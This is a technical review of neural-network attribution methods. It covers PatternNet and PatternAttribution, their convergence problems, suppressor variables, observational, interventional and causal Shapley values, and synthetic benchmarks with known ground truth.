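In their 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 to the images, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For each unit, they regressed the inputs on the unit's output to get a pattern, then used only the pattern's entries for inputs that were active in the given image.

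On clean images, gradient times input gave the crispest maps, partly because black pixels have the value zero and so always score zero. Its maps deteriorated as noise increased, while the pattern-based maps changed much less. The pattern-based maps also concentrated on the centre of the image, where the digits differ, but they often marked the black area beside a digit as more important than the digit. Some of these marks made sense, such as those in the gap at the top of a 4, since closing the gap would turn the 4 into a 9. The paper calls the evaluation preliminary and recommends benchmarks in which the relevant part of the image is known.

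In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues moved on to VGG-16, then a standard network for testing explanation methods. It has 13 convolutional layers, where each unit responds to a small area of the layer below, and three dense layers, where each unit receives input from the whole layer below. The network was already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers estimated the patterns from half of the training images, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors. To measure ρ, they fitted the weights v on the other half and tested on 50,000 further images.

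The filter-based estimator removed some of the correlation between remainder and output in the first layer, but did little better than random directions in the layers above. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. The linear and two-component estimators performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the dense layers.

This is good evidence that filters and patterns differ inside a trained network, as they do in brain recordings. It is weaker evidence that the patterns are right, since the estimators with the highest ρ were the ones designed to maximise it. The gap in the dense layers is also odd, because the linear estimator's formula leaves no covariance with y on the data used to compute it, so its ρ should be close to 1 in every layer. One possible explanation is that the measurement covered only active units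 or the output after the ReLU.

The other experiment tested whole maps. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the patches by their total attribution. They then replaced the top 100, about a sixth of the image, with their average colour one after another. A good map should make the network's confidence in its original answer fall quickly. From best to worst, the methods finished in this order:

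1. two-component patterns, by a large margin
2. identity estimator (gradient times input)
3. filter-based estimator
4. linear patterns
5. random order

The success of the two-component estimator supports the idea that removing distractors improves attributions. The poor result of the linear patterns is harder to reconcile with the theory. These patterns come directly from brain imaging, solve the heartbeat example perfectly, and had about the same ρ as the two-component estimator in the convolutional layers. Yet they ranked last among the non-random methods, behind filters whose ρ was close to random.

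A high ρ for individual units therefore does not guarantee a good map. The backward pass multiplies the patterns of many layers together, and errors in the dense layers affect every layer below them. The example with the bright spots suggests how such errors arise. Over all images, the pattern (0.5, −0.5) leaves a remainder of (d + p/2, d + p/2), which is uncorrelated with the output, so ρ is 1. Among active inputs alone, the remainder rises with the output, and half of the spot is missing from the estimated signal. Linear patterns thus average over cases that a network treats differently. The experiment supports patterns only when they are combined with a correction for ReLUs, which the linear theory does not provide.

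### Later comparisons

Kindermans and colleagues' patch-removal test compared only their own set of estimators. Against a wider field, PatternAttribution was no longer ahead. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, removed tiles from images in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and scored each method by the area between the two curves. With tiles of 14 by 14 pixels on VGG-16, a random ranking scored 0, Integrated Gradients 0.453, PatternAttribution 0.457, Guided Backpropagation 0.493 and their own method 0.585. (Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image, often black, to the actual image, then multiplies by the difference between the two.)

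They also measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside a box around the object. It was 40 percent for PatternAttribution, 17 percent for random scores and 59 percent for the best version of their own method. They observed that PatternAttribution, like Guided Backpropagation, tends to highlight edges.

Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, repeated the patch-removal test on VGG-16 and found PatternAttribution about level with Guided Backpropagation and several methods that average gradients. They also identified a specific weakness. Consider a network that computes

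y = 1 − ReLU(1 − z), where z = x₁ − x₂

The network's output rises with the brain response z until z reaches 1, then stays at 1. When z is 2, the hidden unit is inactive, so nothing passes back through it. PatternAttribution therefore gives both electrodes a score of zero, although the output is 1 only because of the brain response.

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because part of its path runs through the region where the output still rises, but it assigns scores to the heartbeat. Schwarzenberg and Castle combined the two methods by using PatternAttribution's backward pass along the same path. The hybrid did better than all nine alternatives in their test, but it doesn't fully remove the distractor. For a linear model and a reference point of zero, it multiplies gradient times input by the pattern, which turns (4, −3) into (4, 0) in the heartbeat example. The second electrode's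 score is correctly zero, but the first electrode's score still includes three units of heartbeat.

### Convergence to a single direction

The most serious criticism came from Sixt and colleagues, who found that many methods that alter the backward pass largely ignore a network's later layers, even though those layers determine which class the network chooses.

A backward pass of this kind multiplies a vector by one matrix per layer. Let C be the product of the matrices for the early layers, and v the vector that arrives from the later ones. The map is then Cv. Suppose that C has rank one, which means that it equals c γᵀ for two vectors c and γ. Then

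Cv = c (γ·v)

The term in brackets is a single number, so every v produces the same map c with a different scale. Programs usually rescale maps before displaying them, so the later layers can then change only the sign.

Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices approach rank one, except in certain cases. This result applies to the usual form of deep Taylor decomposition and to the variant of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, but not to patterns, which can have negative entries.

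For PatternNet they relied on the formula that converts a filter into a pattern. With Σ for the covariance matrix of a unit's inputs, it is

a = Σw / (w·Σw)

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by Σ and rescales it. The vector converges to the top eigenvector of Σ, the axis along which the data vary most. Computing a pattern amounts to one step of this procedure, so patterns lean towards that axis.

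For example, suppose two inputs are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. Two units with the perpendicular filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), which are only 13 degrees apart. A matrix with these patterns as rows stretches vectors nine times as much along one axis as along the other, and these stretching factors are its singular values. In VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest in almost every layer. If the axes of greatest stretching in successive layers line up, the ratios multiply, so three layers with a ratio of 6 give a combined ratio of 216.

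The formula and the claim that one multiplication by Σ turns a vector towards the top eigenvector are both exact, but neither shows that any particular pattern is wrong. In the heartbeat example, the pattern (1, 0) is exactly right, even though it lies only 41 degrees from the top eigenvector and the filter (1, −1) lies 86 degrees from it. The filter is turned away from the heartbeat, and the conversion has to undo that. The damage occurs when units that detect different things end up with nearly the same pattern, and the measured singular values are the evidence for this.

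The case against PatternAttribution is more empirical, because Sixt and colleagues could not prove that chains of its matrices, which contain the products w ⊙ a, converge. They observed that the largest singular value was much more dominant in these matrices than in the plain weight matrices. In some layers, the favoured axes also lined up in a way that strengthened this dominance, which did not happen with the plain weights. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that these observations come from a single set of patterns for one network.

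They then measured convergence directly by inserting two random vectors at a late layer, passing both back through the network and comparing the results. The cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99 for both pattern methods. PatternNet was among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution was slower, though the difference between the two vectors still shrank exponentially.

Sixt and colleagues also tested the finished maps. When they explained the network's output for a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the maps of converging methods remained almost identical. These maps also changed little when they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer, even after some convolutional layers had become random. In one example, randomising the last layer only flipped the sign of the PatternAttribution map.

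Tests that randomise the network's weights are harder to interpret for pattern-based methods than for others, because patterns computed for the trained weights no longer fit the random ones. Schulz and colleagues left PatternAttribution out of a similar test for this reason. Comparing the maps for different classes avoids this problem, since the network and its patterns stay the same. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" look the same, they cannot show why the network chose one over the other.

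Sixt and colleagues themselves mention a possible defence of PatternNet. If the aim is to recover the signal, convergence to one direction "might be even desired", provided it is the signal direction. This defence is plausible for a model with one target, such as a brain response, but much less convincing for a classifier with many classes, which has many signals to tell apart. Power iteration also favours whatever varies most in the data, which in the heartbeat recording is mainly the heartbeat.

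A map can still do well when one removes patches, despite convergence. Sixt and colleagues point out that ImageNet labels each photograph with a single class, so a map that highlights the main object will often look right whichever class it is supposed to explain. The good results on VGG-16 are therefore possible even if the maps contain little information about the decision.

### Other accounts of altered backward passes

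Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) dispute the explanation by convergence in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They study Guided Backpropagation, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and the related method RectGrad, all of which discard certain negative terms during the backward pass. Their argument begins with a layer of random weights, where a unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the input. An ordinary gradient adds some of the active units' weight vectors and subtracts others. Without the subtractions, the sum resembles the input. They prove this for one layer with many random units, and give a further result suggesting that the resemblance carries over from layer to layer.

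On this account, the maps survive randomisation because random weights reproduce the input just as well as trained ones. Deleting weights should damage the maps more, and when Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16, the maps lost much of their content. This loss is hard to explain if later layers can only rescale a map. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show which input information the network uses, and that readers should not treat them as importance scores.

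The account does not directly apply to PatternNet or PatternAttribution, which replace weights instead of discarding negative terms. Nobody seems to have tested whether deleting weights would affect their maps in the same way.

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined the theory that PatternAttribution cites as its framework. They proved that the decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input if the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input. If the root points do move, the theory hardly restricts how, so it can be used to justify any explanation. PatternAttribution's root point, x − a(w·x), moves with the input, so the method's justification must come from the model of signal and distractor instead. That model makes a clear prediction for linear data, but for a deep network it specifies only what each unit's pattern should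 be and does not establish that multiplying the patterns together yields the signal of the whole network.

### Text and transformers

Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to language. They trained a convolutional network with 150 filters, each covering two neighbouring words, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They scored each word by adding up the attributions over all the numbers that represented it. Word pairs with a clear sentiment received high scores, while common function words scored close to zero. Highlighted words always appeared next to each other, probably because each filter covered two words. Harbecke and colleagues considered these explanations meaningful but did not compare them with other methods or measure their accuracy.

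No one appears to have applied PatternNet or PatternAttribution to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two other methods as standard for transformers: attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, and a version of relevance propagation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and relevance propagation, among other methods, on language models.

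The obstacle is partly practical. Schulz and colleagues could not test PatternAttribution on ResNet-50 because their software did not support connections that skip layers. Sixt and colleagues later added this support to the package they used. Attention is a more basic problem. The derivation of a₊ assumes that a unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas an attention layer computes new weights for every text and multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the text. To extend the method, one would first have to define the filter of such a layer.

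## Whether a noise-cancelling feature counts as important

In the heartbeat example, a gradient map marks both electrodes equally, while a pattern marks only the first. Researchers disagree about which map shows the important features. Some call a feature important only if it is related to the target, which excludes the second electrode, while others include any feature the model's output depends on, so they count both electrodes.

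### Association with the target

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume that it has some statistical relationship with the target. They therefore propose this relationship as a minimum requirement:

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

Independence means that p(xⱼ, y) = p(xⱼ)p(y) for all values, so knowing the feature does not change the probabilities of the target. A feature can be associated with the target and still be unimportant, for instance because the model ignores it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) say in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an explanation method has the "statistical association property" if it gives nonzero scores only to features associated with the target.

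The clinical example in the 2023 paper is a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. Suppose the normal level is 10 in women and 12 in men, and the disease raises it by 2. A reading of 12 then indicates disease in a woman and health in a man. A model can diagnose everyone correctly by computing

disease = 0.5 × marker − male − 5

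where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. A clinician who sees the weight of −1 might conclude that men are less prone to the disease, when the model is only subtracting their higher baseline.

A doctor who knows that sex is unrelated to the disease may make the opposite mistake and decide that the model is unsound. But removing sex from this model would leave it unable to tell ill women from healthy men. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that a high score for a protected attribute may not indicate discrimination, because the model may use the attribute only to remove related variation from other features.

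### Dependence of the output

On the other hand, a noise-cancelling feature can be considered important because the output depends on it. In the model y = x₁ − x₂, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and a score of zero would hide this. If the second electrode came loose and read zero, the whole heartbeat would pass into the output.

Many explanation methods are designed to satisfy an axiom called sensitivity. It requires a feature to get a nonzero score if an input and a reference input differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The readings (4, 3) and (4, 0) differ only at the second electrode and produce outputs of 1 and 4. The second electrode must therefore get a nonzero score under the axiom but a score of zero under the association requirement, so no method can satisfy both.

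Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model really "uses" the feature. They describe a case equivalent to the heartbeat example, in which the output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and state that intervening on the suppressor would not change the output. This is consistent with the slope of −1 because the two claims concern different interventions. A stronger heartbeat raises both readings and leaves the output the same, while changing only the number that the model receives for the second electrode changes the output.

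*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explicitly separates the true features of an object from the inputs of the algorithm, and treats only the inputs as causes of the output. This lets us ask what the algorithm would do with altered inputs without needing to know how the features affect one another in the world.

### Two versions of Shapley values

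The same disagreement divides users of Shapley values, a popular attribution method from game theory. One starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. With two features, the score of the second is

φ₂ = ½[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(1)]

where v gives the expected output after revealing the features in brackets, and v(∅) is the average output.

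Computing v requires averaging over the features not yet revealed. The "interventional" version draws their values from all the data, regardless of the revealed values. The "observational" version draws them only from cases that match the revealed values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the two versions generally agree only when the features are independent.

For a linear model, the interventional score is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. If both averages are zero, the readings (4, 3) get the scores (4, −3), which are the same as gradient times input.

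For the observational version, suppose the brain response and the heartbeat are Gaussian with variances of 1 and 4. The second reading alone leaves the expected output at 0. The first reading alone raises it to 4/5 = 0.8, and both together give 1. The second electrode's score is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.1, and the first electrode's is 0.9. The suppressor's score is much smaller but not zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for two correlated Gaussian channels in which both versions give the suppressor a nonzero score.

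Janzing and colleagues object to the observational version for another reason. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. If both are 1, revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, so the observational version gives each feature a score of ¼. The interventional version gives ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about the model and wants an explanation that is true to the data.

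They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a logistic regression model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and reset them to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because a feature's interventional score, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), is exactly the amount by which resetting that feature lowers a linear model's output.

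The gene experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 genes plus noise. For a lasso model, the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the observational scores spread the credit across the group. An elastic net, which combines lasso and ridge penalties, already spreads the weight across correlated genes. With that model, the interventional ranking worked about as well as the observational one and took seconds instead of hours to produce.

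The gene experiment supports sharing credit among correlated features. It does not test noise cancellation, because the simulated response is a plain sum of 40 genes and the best model gives no weight to any other gene. "True to the data" in this sense also differs from the association requirement, as the heartbeat electrode's score of 0.1 shows. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions "a source of controversy".

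### Exclusive-or

The association requirement has trouble with features that matter only in combination. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product:

y = x₁x₂

This is the exclusive-or problem, in which the target depends on whether the two features differ. If x₁ is 1, y is still equally likely to be 1 or −1, because x₂ is equally likely to be either. The same holds for every other value of either feature. Each feature alone is therefore independent of the target and fails the requirement, although the two together determine the target.

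In the paper that proposed the requirement, Wilming and colleagues reply that relationships which cancel out so exactly are "rather irrelevant in practice". The balance is indeed fragile. If x₂ is 1 in 60 percent of cases, x₁ matches the target in 60 percent of cases and passes the test, but x₂ still fails as long as x₁ remains balanced.

They take images more seriously. Objects of every class may appear in the same places, so single pixels carry little information about the class, and the relations between pixels carry it instead. They leave a definition for such cases to future work, which is a large gap because most explanation methods are meant for models that use these relations.

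Martin and Haufe accept that scoring each feature on its own is not enough. They say that the remedies Haufe and other co-authors proposed in 2025 for additive models and for local linear explanations still amount to refitting each feature to the target separately, and would therefore also miss exclusive-or. Martin and Haufe also illustrate the problem with a product of two features, but they print the feature values as 0 and 1. With those values, each feature alone does predict the product, because the product is 1 only when both features are 1. Their argument works if the values are 1 and −1.

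A suppressor can produce exactly the same data as the exclusive-or problem. Suppose that someone randomly swaps an electrode's two wires, which flips the sign of its reading. Let y be a brain response of 1 or −1, let x₂ be −1 when the wires are swapped and 1 otherwise, and let x₁ = yx₂ be the reading. Multiplying both sides by x₂ gives y = x₁x₂ again. If y and x₂ are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1, every combination of values is as common as in the exclusive-or problem. But here x₂ only corrects the reading and has nothing to do with the brain. No statistical test can tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in what causes what.

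### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe's solution is to supply the missing causal knowledge. In their version of the observational Shapley value, the change that a feature xⱼ makes once the features in a set S are known is

E[y | xⱼ, S] − E[y | S]

where E[y | …] is the average of the target among matching cases. This describes the best possible prediction of the target, not the output of one particular model. In "causal context Shapley", or cc-Shapley, they replace it with

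E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means setting the features in S from outside, regardless of what normally causes them. If someone sets a thermometer's display to 40 degrees by hand, the display no longer provides any information about the weather.

Their smallest example is the blood-sugar test after breakfast, in which carbohydrates and diabetes both raise the glucose reading. They assume that 15 percent of patients have diabetes, that breakfasts average 60 units of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 25, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 10 also affects the reading. For a patient with a reading of 140 after 110 units, the probability of diabetes is:

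| What one knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| Carbohydrates only | 0.15 |
| Glucose only | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.005 |

The ordinary scores are

carbohydrates: ½(0.15 − 0.15) + ½(0.005 − 0.61) ≈ −0.30

glucose: ½(0.61 − 0.15) + ½(0.005 − 0.15) ≈ 0.16

The negative score for carbohydrates comes entirely from the case where the glucose reading has already been observed, because the large breakfast explains that reading away. cc-Shapley instead sets the glucose value, which then gives no information about diabetes. The probability therefore stays at 0.15 with or without the carbohydrates, and their score is zero. The score for glucose stays at 0.16 because nothing in the example causes the size of the breakfast, so setting it has the same effect on the prediction as observing it.

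The method also distinguishes the two cases that no statistical test can tell apart. When y is 1, each feature in the exclusive-or problem gets a score of ½, because both are causes of the target. In the swapped-wires case, the reading gets ½ and the record of the swap gets zero.

cc-Shapley thereby abandons the original requirement in one respect, since it credits exclusive-or features that are independent of the target. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature scores zero if the causal diagram contains no open path between it and the target, where a path through an unobserved collider counts as closed. In the exclusive-or problem an arrow runs directly from each feature to the target, so the proof does not cover it.

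Unlike ordinary Shapley values, cc-Shapley scores also don't add up to the difference between the final prediction and the average. In the breakfast example they add up to 0.16, although the patient's risk has fallen from 15 percent to almost nothing. A reader who saw only these scores would think the test had raised the risk.

A larger obstacle is that one has to know the causal diagram, and Martin and Haufe assume that no hidden variable affects several of the variables in it. They also note that the method doesn't suit images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next. The method also doesn't explain a given model. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes and colleagues, 2020) presents an approach that does use the model's output, and that lets a change in one feature alter the features it causes. It also compares the resulting scores with the marginal and conditional versions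 for linear models. On the breakfast example, Martin and Haufe find that this approach again gives carbohydrates a negative score, which they consider false. The score does describe the model fairly, though, because the model's output falls when one enters a larger breakfast.

### Drawing causal conclusions

A pattern meets the association requirement in the linear case, but association does not establish a cause. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions are justified. They call a feature relevant for encoding if it is associated with the experimental condition on its own, and relevant for decoding if it is still associated with the condition once all the other features are known.

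The conclusions depend on whether the condition comes before the brain activity, as a stimulus does, or after it, as a movement does:

| Encoding | Decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Relevant | The feature is an effect of it | Inconclusive |
| Relevant | Irrelevant | It is an indirect effect | It is not a direct cause |
| Irrelevant | Relevant | It provides context | It provides context |
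| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Neither effect nor context | Neither cause nor context |

A feature's relevance for decoding alone is never enough to tell whether the feature is an effect of the stimulus. The heartbeat electrode is relevant but is not an effect of the stimulus. Conversely, if a stimulus activates one region, which then activates another, the second region is an effect but may be irrelevant for decoding because the first already contains any information about the stimulus that the second could add.

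If the experimenter randomises the stimulus, relevance for encoding is enough on its own to show that a feature is an effect of the stimulus, but not that it causes a response. If one region triggers a hand movement and also activates a second region, both will be associated with the movement, but suppressing the second would not stop the hand. Whether an effect is direct or indirect also depends on which regions one records, since adding a region can turn a direct effect into an indirect one.

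Weichwald and colleagues prefer the word "context" to "confound" for features such as the heartbeat electrode, because the role of these features is itself informative. They see converting a filter to a pattern as an easy way to get an encoding model from a decoder, which lets one use both columns of the table. This works if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, since zero covariance then implies independence.

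They applied the rules to EEG from 18 men told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The results suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the sensorimotor or visual areas, while rhythms in areas such as the precuneus changed only because of other activity.

The rules assume that causal links always produce a statistical dependence, an assumption known as faithfulness. Exclusive-or violates this assumption. If a movement were triggered when exactly one of two brain regions was active, each region would be irrelevant for encoding, and the rules would wrongly class both as context.

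### Matching the quantity to the purpose

Haufe and colleagues blame much of the confusion on methods that have no stated problem to solve, so the algorithm ends up defining importance. They want researchers to state the problem first, define a correct answer, and only then design a method and test it on data where the answer is known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues instead that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually "ill-posed" and amounts to choosing between axioms. It recommends that authors report their assumptions, and offers a ten-item checklist.

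The question is easier to answer once one has fixed the purpose. In the breakfast example, the best model computes

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109)

and carbohydrates matter for some purposes but not for others:

| Purpose | Suitable quantity | Result for carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out how a wrong entry would affect the model | Weight, gradient or interventional Shapley value | Entering 10 units too many lowers the log-odds by 1.6 |
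| Predicting the model's response to a real change | Weights plus knowledge of how the features affect one another | Eating 10 more units raises glucose by 4, so the output stays the same |
| Finding out what is related to the disease | Pattern or another measure of association, plus a search for interactions | No association |
| Advising the patient | Causal effect on the disease itself | No effect in this example |

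Haufe and colleagues maintain that the association property is necessary for debugging models, for scientific discovery and for choosing what to change. Their argument is strong for discovery, apart from interactions, and for choosing what to change, since changing a suppressor doesn't change the target. It is too broad for debugging. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs a method that gives the suppressor a nonzero score. If the engineer instead wants to know whether the model has picked up a suspicious correlation, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class, a high score isn't enough to tell, because a harmless suppressor can get one too.

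Mixing up the purposes is most harmful when people act on an explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest input change that would alter a decision. Wilming and colleagues show that, for two correlated Gaussian channels, this change always involves the suppressor. In the breakfast example, such an explanation could lead a patient to report a larger breakfast, which would improve the test result but leave the diabetes untreated. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment has the same limitation because it measured how far the applicants' predicted risk fell, not whether the changes would have made anyone more likely to repay.

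## Tests of explanation methods on data with known noise-cancelling features

Nobody knows exactly which pixels of an ordinary photograph carry information about its label and which only help to cancel noise. Researchers therefore build artificial data, placing the signal and noise themselves, to measure how often explanation methods confuse the two. Most of these tests define importance as a feature's relation to the target, so they count a high score on a signal-free feature as a mistake. A method can fail them even if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on.

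### Two features and an exact answer

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues calculated the scores of common methods for a model with two features. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The second feature is therefore a suppressor whenever c is not zero. Scaled to length 1, the best weights are

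w₁ = α and w₂ = −αc·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

To get the pattern, Wilming and colleagues multiply these weights by the covariance matrix of the noise, which gives αs₁²(1 − c²) for the first feature and 0 for the second. Multiplying by the covariance matrix of all the data instead would include the variance of z and raise the first entry to α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)). The second entry would still be zero because z does not appear in x₂.

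"Pixel flipping" measures how much worse a model performs without a feature. In its simplest form, one sets the feature's weight to zero and computes the increase in mean squared error. For the suppressor this increase is

−w₂²s₂² − 2w₁w₂c·s₁s₂ = −α²c²s₁² + 2α²c²s₁² = α²c²s₁²

The first term is noise that disappears along with x₂, and the second is noise from x₁ that x₂ no longer cancels. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values instead, so the noise in x₂ stays in the output without cancelling anything, and the score doubles. The last two columns of the table give the scores for c = 0.8 and s₁ = s₂ = 1:

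| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of suppressor x₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | α | −αc·s₁/s₂ | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| Pattern (full covariance) | α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)) | 0 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Pixel flipping | 2α − α² + α²s₁²(2c² − 1) | α²c²s₁² | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Permutation importance | 2α + 2α²c²s₁² | 2α²c²s₁² | 2.34 | 0.78 |

LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around one input and reports its weights, approximately returns the gradient here. Integrated Gradients also gives the suppressor a nonzero score. The paper's formula for that score contains squared feature values, but for a linear model the score is the weight times the feature's difference from the reference input.

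The following methods give the suppressor exactly zero:

- the pattern, and with it PatternNet and PatternAttribution
- M-plots, which show the model's average output among observations that share a value of the feature
- the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which is the standard deviation of that average
- Shapley values that divide up R², if one computes them from a single model containing both features

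M-plots and FIRM give a score of zero because, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the average output is the same for every value of x₂. The suppressor's Shapley values are zero because each feature's share of R² is its weight times its correlation with the target, and the suppressor's correlation is zero. This result depends on a shortcut that avoids training a new model for each set of features. With retraining, the suppressor's score is half the amount by which it raises R², or 0.12 in the example. The paper's own formula makes the suppressor's score negative because it uses weights of length 1 instead of least-squares weights.

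Wilming and colleagues point out that all the methods on the list use the correlations in the training data. A method that examines only the model cannot detect that x₂ shares noise with x₁. The zeros also require the best model, because the output of a model that cancels too much or too little noise is correlated with x₂.

### Tests that remove features

Researchers often judge an explanation method by its "faithfulness", meaning how quickly a model's performance drops when they remove the features the method ranks highest. The calculation for pixel flipping shows that methods score better on such a test when they mark suppressors.

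The effect is large in the earlier example of ten scalp electrodes and a chest sensor, where the variances are 1 for the brain response, 4 for the heartbeat and 1 for each electrode's hiss. The model averages the ten electrodes and subtracts the chest reading, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.1. Removing one scalp electrode raises the error by 0.04, whereas removing the chest sensor raises it by 4, a hundred times as much. The test therefore gives a good score to a map that ranks the chest sensor first and a bad score to a map of the brain response, which correctly ranks it last.

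The same bias may have affected the patch-removal tests of PatternAttribution on photographs by putting maps that skipped noise-cancelling patches at a disadvantage. The number of such patches in the photographs is unknown.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming and colleagues also object that changing correlated features one at a time produces inputs unlike any the model was trained on, because these features do not change independently in the real data. The model's response to such inputs reveals little about how it behaves in normal use. A removal test is still suitable for predicting what happens when a sensor fails.

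### A benchmark with 64 pixels

Wilming and colleagues tested many methods on images of 8 by 8 pixels, with the signal in the two left corners and the distractor in the two upper ones, as in the earlier simulation with 64 channels. Each image is a weighted sum

x = λ₁a·y + λ₂d·ρ + λ₃η

where y is the class label (1 or −1), a is the signal's pattern, d is the distractor's pattern, ρ is the distractor's random strength and η is other correlated noise. The signal's share λ₁ took five values from 0 to 0.08, and the distractor and the other noise split the rest equally. For each value there were 100 datasets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation.

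The classifiers were a logistic regression and a neural network with a single layer, which is also a linear model. Both performed at chance on new images when λ₁ was 0 and almost perfectly when it was 0.08. The main measure of an explanation was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen signal-free one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second measure was the share of marked pixels that were signal pixels, at a threshold that excluded 90 percent of the signal-free pixels. This measure hardly penalises a method for missing some signal pixels, which is reasonable because a model need not use all of them.

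When λ₁ was 0, every method scored at chance. For λ₁ of 0.04 and 0.08, clear differences appeared:

| Methods | Result |
|---|---|
| Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Highest scores, close to perfect at 0.08 |
| Correlation of each pixel with the output | Next best, but more variable |
| SHAP (a package for Shapley values), LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| LIME and two permutation measures | Levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6 |

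The permutation measures and LRP gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, much more importance than the lower left corner, which contains only signal. They mostly marked the pixels needed to extract the signal from the upper left corner.

A harder version of the test left out the signal in the lower left corner, so the distractor covered all the signal pixels. The methods that mark suppressors became clearly less precise, while the pattern-based methods still scored highest.

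This is strong evidence that the pattern methods do what their theory predicts, but little evidence about whether they explain individual decisions. Wilming and colleagues noticed that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced almost the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and that this map barely resembled the image. This must happen for a linear model, because the image affects only the scale and sign of these maps.

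### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

To go beyond linear data, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image problems from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris. A classifier has to distinguish images containing a T from images containing an L, or detect how the two are combined:

| Problem | How the class appears in the image |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the upper left or an L near the lower right, added to the background |
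| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, multiplied with the background |
| Moving shapes | One shape, shifted at random and rotated in steps of 90 degrees |
| Exclusive-or | Both shapes in every image, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other |

Each dataset contains 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The background is independent noise in every pixel, the same kind of noise after heavy smoothing, or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so a model can use the pixels beside a shape to cancel the noise on it.

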